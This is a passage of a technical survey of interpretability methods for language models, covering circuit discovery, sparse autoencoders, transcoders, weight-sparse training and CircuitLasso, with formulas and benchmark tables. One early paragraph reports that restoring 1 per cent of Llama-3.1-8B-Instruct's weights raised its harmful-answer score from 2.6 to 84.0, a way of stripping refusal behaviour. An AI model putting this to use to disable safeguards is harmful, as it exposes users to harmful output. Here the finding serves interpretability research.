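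Learned masks and gradients are closely related. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, MAttr produces, on average, the same ranking as a form of integrated gradients. Further training improves that ranking by testing the mask and adjusting the scores.

MAttr was also used to find which weights make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. Restoring the selected 1 per cent of the weights to their values before instruction training raised the model's score on a test of harmful answers from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score for following instructions fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. When a gradient method chose the 1 per cent, the harmful-answer score was 59.5 and the instruction-following score was 47.5. This is useful evidence for learned masks because the tests measure the model's behaviour after its weights have actually been changed.

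### Learning to search

All the methods above start again for each new behaviour. MechRL, introduced by Khadka, uses reinforcement learning, which means training by reward, to produce a single search policy for many behaviours. The search starts from the 3,000 connections with the highest EAP-IG scores. At each step, the policy cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cuts everything that leaves one component, or stops. The reward is the change in

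Φ = w(1 − k/3,000) − λ max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of connections left, f is the circuit's faithfulness, τ is the target for f, and w and λ are weights. Smaller circuits increase Φ, but a large λ makes it costly to fall below the target.

Khadka trained the policy on 12 behaviours of GPT-2 small and tested it on seven others. Without more training, it returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 connections. Brief extra training on each new behaviour reduced this to between 290 and 700, with a faithfulness of 0.89 or higher. Khadka acknowledges that searching separately for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits and takes less computation. The policy also cannot restore a connection that EAP-IG left out of the first 3,000. For some training behaviours, keeping all 3,000 gave a faithfulness of only 0.85.

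### How the methods rank

Circuits found by hand are an unreliable standard, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, each trained to carry out a particular algorithm through specified components. ACDC recovered these circuits much better than subnetwork probing, an older mask method, and showed no statistically significant difference from EAP-IG. The models are tiny and each performs only one task, so success on them does not guarantee success on a language model.

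The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses real language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. *MIB* (2025) describes its public leaderboard, which ranks methods on a private test set. The circuit section has 12 pairings of four models with several tasks, and the largest model is Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers submit either a ranking of components or connections, or circuits of several sizes. The score, called CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which ranges from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model.

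*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well on this benchmark. By September 2026, MAttr led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, while the next entry averaged 1.95.

A circuit that reproduces the full model at every size would score about 1. Higher scores require overshoot, in which the circuit exaggerates the behaviour, so these numbers don't mean that MAttr's circuits match the models almost three times as well. For example, if the full model has a logit difference of 4, the other prompt gives 0, and removing the heads that suppress the right answer raises the difference to 8, the circuit's faithfulness is 2. MAttr's training for the benchmark maximises the logit difference, which encourages overshoot. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a rival method,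 finds that most of MAttr's lead comes from overshoot.

Arora and colleagues point out this problem and add that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. They therefore also measured how often a circuit favors the right answer, giving more weight to small circuits. On this measure, standard MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on component type. These results are a better guide to MAttr's advantage than the leaderboard gap.

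### The largest models so far

The following table lists the largest model used with each method in the experiments above. Attribution patching appears with GUIDED-AP because it supplies the initial estimates.

| Method | Largest model | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching and GUIDED-AP | Qwen3-32B | neurons in three layers |
| Edge pruning | CodeLlama-13B | connections |
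| Second-order correction | Gemma-2-9B | attention heads |
| MAttr | Llama-3.1-8B | connections, components, learned features and weights |
| RelP | Qwen2-7B | components and running totals |
| EAP-IG | Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B | connections |
| MechRL | GPT-2 small | connections |

The table omits AtP*, which Zhang and colleagues also ran on Gemma-2-9B. The 32-billion-parameter result shows that the estimates remain usable for individual neurons at that size. Zhang and colleagues did not test the neurons jointly, so the result does not show that a complete circuit can be recovered there.

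Finding suitable prompts can be as much of an obstacle as computing time. Most of these methods need pairs of prompts that match word for word except for the difference under study. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such pairs are easy to make from templates but much harder to construct for natural text or tasks with several steps. Some methods don't need pairs. For example, IBCircuit, which is included in the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, trains a mask on ordinary prompts alone. However, it makes 1,000 passes through the training data by default, so it requires much more computation.

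## Can the units of analysis be changed so that few of them matter?

The methods of the previous section rank a model's components without changing them. If a behaviour is spread over thousands of neurons that each also contribute to several other behaviours, even a perfect ranking produces a list too long to interpret. Researchers have therefore tried to change the units by training a second network to split activations into more specific features, searching for directions that behave like the variables of a known algorithm, or training the model itself so that few of its parts interact.

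### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

A language model has to represent far more concepts than a layer has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it stores them as overlapping directions, which causes little confusion because most concepts are absent from any one text. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and texts about football produce the activations (1, 0), texts about cooking (0, 1) and texts about law (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron then responds to football and law, and the second to cooking and law, so researchers call both neurons polysemantic.

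The hypothesis is hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows which concepts it uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore built a five-layer language model with specialised neurons and trained it on children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on their values. To measure how specialised the neurons were, they had a larger language model describe each sampled neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to judge whether new texts would activate it. These judgements were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing.

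They then trained an ordinary dense block to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Each neuron in the dense block mixed about 150 of the specialised neurons. At least in this small model, compression alone was enough to produce polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

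f = ReLU(W x + c)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of learned feature i, vᵢ is its direction, with a length of 1, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W, c, b and the directions are all adjustable. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and λ sets the price of using features. Many newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the K strongest features on each input.

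In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could describe a text about law as 0.71 of football plus 0.71 of cooking, or as 1 of law. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1.41 in the first description and 1 in the second, so training favours a separate feature for law. However, a text about football and cooking in equal parts could have exactly the same activation, and the autoencoder would then mislabel it as law. The training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation.

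A transcoder has the same structure but imitates a computation instead of copying its result. It receives the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output:

‖MLP(x) − ŷ(x)‖² + a sparsity penalty

Researchers can then replace the block with the transcoder and follow the connections between learned features through the transcoder's weights.

Because the specialised neurons in their model are known, Korznikov and colleagues could check how well the transcoder and the autoencoder find them. They gave both methods the correct number of units and of active units. They then matched each true neuron to the most similar learned direction, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The test favours the transcoder, since the sparse block has almost the same mathematical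 form and a transcoder could in principle copy it exactly. Even so, a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so neither method recovered the true units reliably.

### Circuits made of learned features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used autoencoders to build circuits in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained one for every attention output, every MLP output and every point of the residual stream, with 64 times as many learned features as the activation has entries. No autoencoder is perfect, so they added whatever it missed as an error term ε:

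x = b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ + ε

This equation is exact, so the model's behaviour doesn't change when researchers treat the learned features and error terms as its components. The search then has four steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and record every learned feature and error term.
2. Estimate the effect of each on the output, here the preference for "is" over "are", with the gradient methods of the previous section.
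3. Keep those whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate and filter the connections between them in the same way.

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 of these units accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. Part of this advantage comes from the error terms, since each one is a whole vector that counts as a single unit. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. The 86-unit circuit that they interpreted by hand was also less complete, with a faithfulness of only 0.21.

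They also put the circuits to practical use with a procedure called SHIFT, which removes a classifier's reliance on irrelevant signals. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, much as stained fingers can stand in for smoking. The steps of SHIFT are:

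1. Find the circuit of learned features behind the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, through the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data with those features still removed.

The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table shows the results on a balanced test set, in percentages. A gender accuracy of 50 means that the output carries no information about gender, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of gender and profession.

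| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Without using any balanced labels, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. This is stronger evidence for learned features than a small circuit is, because removing the features changed the classifier's behaviour on new people as expected from the features' descriptions. However, the shortcut was one that a person can easily recognise. If part of a shortcut is in an error term or in a feature with a misleading description, the person inspecting the circuit cannot remove that part.

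### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic researchers used transcoders to trace how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each learned feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. They then build a graph:

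1. Run the model on the prompt and replace its MLP blocks with the transcoder, adding error terms so that the output stays exactly the same.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at the values they had on this prompt. The input to every learned feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones.
3. Give each connection a weight equal to the earlier feature's activation times the amount that one unit of it adds to the later feature's input.
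4. Work backwards from the output to find how much each feature contributes along all paths, and discard those that contribute least.

For the last step, the absolute weights of the connections into each unit are rescaled so that they add up to 1. If B is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B + B² + B³ + … = (I − B)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an output gets three quarters of its input from feature P and one quarter from Q, P gets half of its input from R and half from S, and Q gets all of its input from S. R's influence on the output is then 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, and S's is 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625, so pruning would discard R before S.

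Because the connections are linear, this takes far fewer runs than testing them one by one. The researchers then group similar features by hand and check the graph by changing the features in the original model. In one well-known case, a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin".

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and add that the connections between features are too noisy to interpret across prompts in general, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt.

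A more basic doubt is whether the transcoder itself is faithful to the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known multi-step circuit, which a cross-layer transcoder represented as a sum of one-step circuits. In the Dallas example, this would mean a direct connection from Dallas to Austin when the model really goes through Texas. Training may reward such a shortcut because it gives the right output and can need fewer active features. When intermediate features appear in the graph, changing them in the original model offers some protection, but their absence doesn't prove that the model skipped the step.

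### Are neurons good enough after all?

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether small circuits need a dictionary. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP block applies a non-linear function to each of its neurons separately, then mixes the results into an output vector. Researchers had treated the entries of this output as neurons, but the mixing gives those entries no special role. Using the values before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B.

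Scoring the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the remaining gap with circuits made of learned features. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect circuit faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, and removing them nearly eliminated the behaviour. In the Dallas task, groups of neurons represented the intermediate state, and changing them altered the model's answer.

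Neuron circuits have no error terms and need no dictionary, so they avoid two of the main problems with learned features. But the result concerns the number of units and doesn't show how easy they are to understand. In SHIFT, Marks and colleagues abandoned neurons because almost none were interpretable. The neurons they tried were output entries in a model much smaller than Llama, so the failure may not carry over to Llama's neurons. Still, a circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons may be harder to read than one of 200 specific features.

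### Do the learned features hold up?

Marks and colleagues found that the error terms accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Even with only 10 per cent of the variance unexplained, the typical error is √0.1, or about 32 per cent, of the typical variation in the activation. The size of the error also does not show how much it matters, as the collapse without the residual-stream errors showed.

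A larger dictionary reduces the error but can make individual features less reliable. If one learned feature responds to mathematics and another to algebra, training can reduce the sparsity penalty by switching off the first when the second is active. The mathematics feature then fails to activate on texts about algebra. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 easily described features in a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth.

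That is only about 6 per cent of the describable features, so most of them did well. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79 per cent of the features in dictionaries of this size, mostly because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened texts. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 to a million features. A safety check that relies on a single "harmful request" feature could therefore miss some harmful requests even if the feature never gives a false alarm.

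Dictionaries also depend on the random values from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations of Llama 3 8B with different random starting values. In dictionaries with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. This is a failure of identifiability like the one with "smokes" and "buys cigarettes". Two researchers could therefore study the same behaviour of the same model, make no mistakes and publish circuits with different units.

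The most direct way to test whether a model depends on a feature is to delete the feature. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for features that respond to a single word and its variants. These features make a convenient test case because no one disputes that deleting one should make its word less likely. To delete a feature, they subtracted its contribution fᵢvᵢ from the activation. They then compared the change in the word's logit with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength.

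Deleting the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one dictionary. The table groups these results by family, a set of dictionaries trained with the same recipe. The last column gives the share of features whose word stayed within twice its earlier rank after the deletion, when the researchers converted the layer directly into word scores. A high share suggests that other features can do the same job.

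| Model | Dictionary family | Layers with a significant effect | Word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

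Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the dictionary family. The LlamaScope results are weak evidence for this, because those dictionaries belong to different models from the others. The two rows for Gemma 3 1B are better evidence, because they compare two dictionaries for the same model. One gave significant effects in about a third of the layers and the other in nearly three quarters. A researcher who tested only the first might conclude that these features hardly matter.

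The effect of a deletion also depended on its depth. In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter, but early deletions did more damage to the layers that followed. A test that measures only the output will therefore underrate early features, even though many later computations rely on them.

Most of these effects are also small for features described as "necessary". Deleting a feature for a noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.06 on average, which reduces the odds of that word by about 6 per cent. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which reduces the odds by about 41 per cent. The tests show that single-word features usually have some effect, but they are unusually simple and make up only a small part of a dictionary, less than 2 per cent even in GPT-2 small.

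Broader behaviours involve many relevant features. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are more active the more a text resembles a story. They found 2,529 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, and deleted them as a set because testing each one would have taken too long. The deletion made the models worse at predicting text, especially stories. The correlation between the damage and how story-like a text was was 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama, compared with less than 0.1 for random sets of the same size.

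These sets make up only 0.6 and 0.1 per cent of the dictionaries, but they are far too large for a person to study one feature at a time. Liu and colleagues chose the features by correlation and tested them only together, so some may play no causal role, like the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small.

### Finding the direction of a named variable

A dictionary is useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. If they already suspect that a model follows a certain algorithm, they can search directly for the part of its activations that represents one of the algorithm's variables. Under causal abstraction, a framework Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

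Suppose a model adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first calculates the subtotal T = a + b and then adds c. For "2 + 3 + 4", T is 5 and the answer is 9. For "5 + 1 + 7", T is 6 and the answer is 13. If we copy only the second subtotal into the first calculation, the algorithm gives 6 + 4 = 10. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also answer 10 when we copy whatever part of its activations stores T.

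That part need not be a neuron. Distributed alignment search, from the same group of researchers, looks for a direction or a small set of directions instead. For a single direction u of length 1, copying the variable from activation a′ into activation a gives

a_new = a + (u · a′ − u · a) u

This changes a only along u. For example, with a = (3, 1), a′ = (1, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the values along u are 2.6 and 4.6, so a_new = (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). The search works as follows:

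1. Write down the algorithm and choose a variable and a layer.
2. Draw many pairs of inputs and calculate the answer that the algorithm gives when the variable is copied from one to the other.
3. Start with a random u, make the copy in the network, and adjust u by gradient descent until the network gives those answers. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. On new pairs, count how often the network gives the predicted answer.

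For several variables or directions, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation space and copies some of the rotated coordinates. The compute required doesn't depend on the size of any dictionary, but someone has to supply the algorithm. Yin and colleagues point out that such methods require knowing in advance what to look for, so they can confirm a mechanism but not discover an unexpected one.

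A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions, and some variables may be stored along curves. Allowing any reversible map would remove this restriction, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test would then be uninformative, because under mild assumptions such a map can make a network match almost any algorithm.

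The addition example shows why. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently flexible map can recover a, b and c from the activation, add a and b itself, and output the sum as the variable T. After the copy, the reverse map can look up an activation that makes the network output 10. The agreement is perfect, but the map did the addition. The researchers even obtained perfect scores on the John and Mary task with a randomly initialised network that cannot do it.

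The reply is that the map must be restricted so that it cannot compute the answer itself. A rotation can reorient the activations but cannot multiply them together or look up an answer in a table, so if copying one direction gives the right answer on thousands of new pairs, the network probably did most of the calculation. This restriction makes the test useful again, but the test now depends on an assumption about how networks store information. If the assumption is wrong, the search will miss variables that are there. Sutter and colleagues accept this point, and the dilemma in their title is that once we give up straight directions, we have no principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

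### Training the model to be sparse

All these methods try to untangle a trained model. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

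An autoencoder's dictionary ensures that few features are active at once, but each feature may still interact with many others. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, removing most of the weights directly ensures that there are few interactions. A neuron with few connections also can't easily mix many concepts.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that performed well enough with everything else held at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark,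 another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string.

Understanding another circuit led researchers to predict an error that nobody would have predicted from the model's outputs alone. The model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. This average should become too weak in a very long list, and the model did begin to close long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

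Individual weights are also easier to interpret in weight-sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and had a language model write a rule for where in a text this made a difference. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. On new text, a rule passed reliably for about 15 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70M.

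The circuits may also be less trustworthy than they look. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the experiment on short English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search also found circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. When the task was to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, about 30 units were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten.

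In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people. The two were always of opposite sex in the examples used to search for circuits, so a circuit could pass by detecting the second person's sex and choosing the other pronoun. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people were of the same sex, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent. The post attributes this failure to the search for circuits, not to the sparse training. It adds that replacing activations with zeros made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful to the model.

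The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. For a fixed number of parameters, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes both the size limit and the heavy computation needed for training as unsolved problems.

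Researchers have proposed using sparse models to study dense ones. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate activations between it and an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model switched to the other mark. Training a sparse model only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception, might take little enough compute to be practical.

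Keeping the weights dense and limiting only the number of active neurons seems to cost less. In the small models of Korznikov and colleagues, the prediction loss followed

L ≈ 1.70 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015,

where M is the width of the MLP blocks relative to the rest of the network and K is the number of neurons that may be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the blocks 2.3 times as wide compensates for it. Whether this holds for larger models is unknown, and the rule leaves the attention heads as dense as before.

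### Building named concepts into the model

The largest model designed to be interpretable takes a different route. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with some 33,000 concepts. They then added a layer between the body of the transformer and its output, and trained it to express the model's state as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder. The logit of a word y therefore splits exactly into separate contributions:

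logit(y) = Σ cₖ (eₖ · w_y) + r · w_y

Here cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its direction, w_y is the output direction of the word, and r is everything the named concepts don't cover. A user can reduce a concept's influence by lowering cₖ.

A concept layer is much more efficient than sparse weights. It accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters, which would fall below 1 per cent in the largest models. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller models covering a thousandfold range of computation, the loss in capability did not grow with scale, and a larger share of each prediction went through the named concepts.

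These are the company's own measurements. The design also makes only the last step transparent. The sum shows which concepts favoured a word, but an ordinary transformer computes the strength of each concept. If the medical concept "smoking" is active, we can't tell from the formula whether the model inferred it from a mention of cigarettes or of stained fingers. To find out, we still have to search the model's inputs and components.

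### Use on production models

By late 2026, dictionaries of learned features were the approach with the clearest published record on commercial models. In 2025 Anthropic applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which it was then selling, to study behaviours such as reasoning in several steps, planning rhymes and refusing harmful requests. The other approaches have mostly remained on open or purpose-built models:

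| Approach | Largest model in the work above | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits (Marks and colleagues) | Pythia-70M | error terms, and the cost of training dictionaries |
| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | one prompt at a time, with attention frozen |
| Neuron circuits (Arora, Wu and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B | neurons can be hard to interpret |
| Weight-sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
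| Named concepts (Madsen and colleagues) | Steerling-8B | explains only the last step |

Applying the method to a commercial model shows that a large developer has the resources for the computation, but it doesn't show that the explanations are complete. The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

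## Can dependencies be learned without intervening?

Two adjacent layers of a small language model can have more than a billion possible connections between learned features, too many to test one by one. Some researchers therefore infer the connections from observational data. Yin and colleagues' CircuitLasso records a model's activations on many prompts and fits a sparse regression to them. Other methods compare the weights of the feature dictionaries and the model instead, without recording activations. Both approaches are fast, but the connections they find are only predictions of what an intervention would do.

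### How CircuitLasso works

CircuitLasso predicts each component's activation from the activations of earlier components. It chooses a matrix A that solves

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁, with A[i, j] = 0 unless i comes before j in the network

X has one row for each component and one column for each prompt, and A[i, j] is the strength of the arrow from i to j. The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is the lasso penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients.

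The penalty shrinks every coefficient and sets the weak ones to exactly zero, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Suppose a component has only one possible parent, with a variance of 1, and we average the squared errors over the prompts. With λ = 0.2, an ordinary regression coefficient of 0.30 shrinks to 0.20, and one of 0.08 becomes zero.

The order of a transformer's layers fixes the direction of every arrow, so CircuitLasso doesn't need the condition against loops that *Gradient-based Causal Feature Selection* imposes. It fits a separate lasso regression for each component. The layer order also excludes a component's effects from its candidate parents, which prevents the mistake of selecting cough as a cause of lung disease.

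For learned features, CircuitLasso usually fits one matrix for each pair of consecutive layers. With 32,768 features per layer, each matrix takes 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Each feature in the later layer has its own regression, so a program can run the regressions in batches and store only the nonzero coefficients.

### When it is cheaper than EAP-IG

Both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG, the integrated-gradient method for scoring connections, need a forward pass on every prompt to record activations. Beyond that, Yin and colleagues estimate the costs as

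EAP-IG: 12MSnd²(2 + f) + 12MSn²d + MLd

CircuitLasso: ML(L − 1)d² / (2√ε)

Here M is the number of prompts, n is their length in tokens, S is the number of transformer blocks, L is the number of places where we record activations, and d is the number of activations at each place. The MLP blocks are f times as wide as the rest of the network, and ε is the error allowed in solving the regression. EAP-IG needs more compute for longer prompts because it runs the model again, whereas CircuitLasso averages each activation over the tokens before fitting the regression.

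CircuitLasso is cheaper under either of two conditions:

- The prompts are much shorter than d, but n > L(L − 1) / [24S(2 + f)√ε].
- The prompts are much longer than d, and n > √(L(L − 1)d / [24S√ε]).

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and f = 4. If we record the attention and MLP outputs of every block, L is 24 and the first threshold is 0.32/√ε, which is 32 tokens for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 320 for ε = 10⁻⁶. The formulas omit constant factors, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They are also based on one gradient calculation per prompt. EAP-IG usually uses five, which would lower the threshold to about a fifth. Recording outputs at fewer places favours CircuitLasso, because the computation it needs grows with the square of L.

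### Accuracy on known circuits

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, whose small transformers have known circuits. They counted the connections that a method missed or added by mistake.

| Method | Mean number of wrong connections | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso with nonlinear regressions | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |
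| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

The CircuitLasso paper describes its result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy". CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast, but neither was very accurate. In the sixteen synthetic tasks, the true circuits have 3.31 connections on average, so a method that always returned an empty circuit would average 3.31 errors. CircuitLasso averaged about 2.35 and EAP-IG 2.19.

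On a typical synthetic task, CircuitLasso found 40 per cent of the true connections, compared with 49 per cent for EAP-IG. It found none on four of the 16 tasks, while EAP-IG found none on one. CircuitLasso's main advantage was adding slightly fewer false connections. The sparsity penalty explains both the missed connections and the fewer false ones, since it removes weak connections whether or not they are real.

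### Removing gender from a classifier

The researchers also repeated the experiment in which SHIFT removed gender cues from a classifier of professors and nurses. They trained a sparse linear classifier on the learned features of a single layer, identified the gender-related features by hand and set them to zero. This took 107 seconds on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and 37 seconds on Pythia-70M, compared with 258. These times exclude inspecting the features.

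Each cell in the table gives the percentage of professions the classifier identified correctly, followed by its accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where it was least accurate.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
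| Linear probing | 84.0 / 70.0 | 90.5 / 87.5 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

Linear probing also trains a classifier on a few learned features and drops the irrelevant ones. A concept bottleneck, which is supervised, passes the prediction through a layer that filters features. On both Gemma models, these two simpler methods did far better than CircuitLasso when its classifier was not retrained. Retraining the classifier after removing features put CircuitLasso slightly ahead in identifying professions, but on Gemma 2 9B the concept bottleneck matched its accuracy on the worst group.

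The speed comparison is also less favourable than it looks, because SHIFT searches for a circuit, while this version of CircuitLasso fits one regression from one layer to the label and learns no connections between layers. Yin and colleagues call the experiment a demonstration of usefulness, not a test of circuit learning. It is good evidence that a sparse classifier can quickly find features worth inspecting, but it provides no evidence about how features depend on one another.

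### A traced circuit in GPT-2 small

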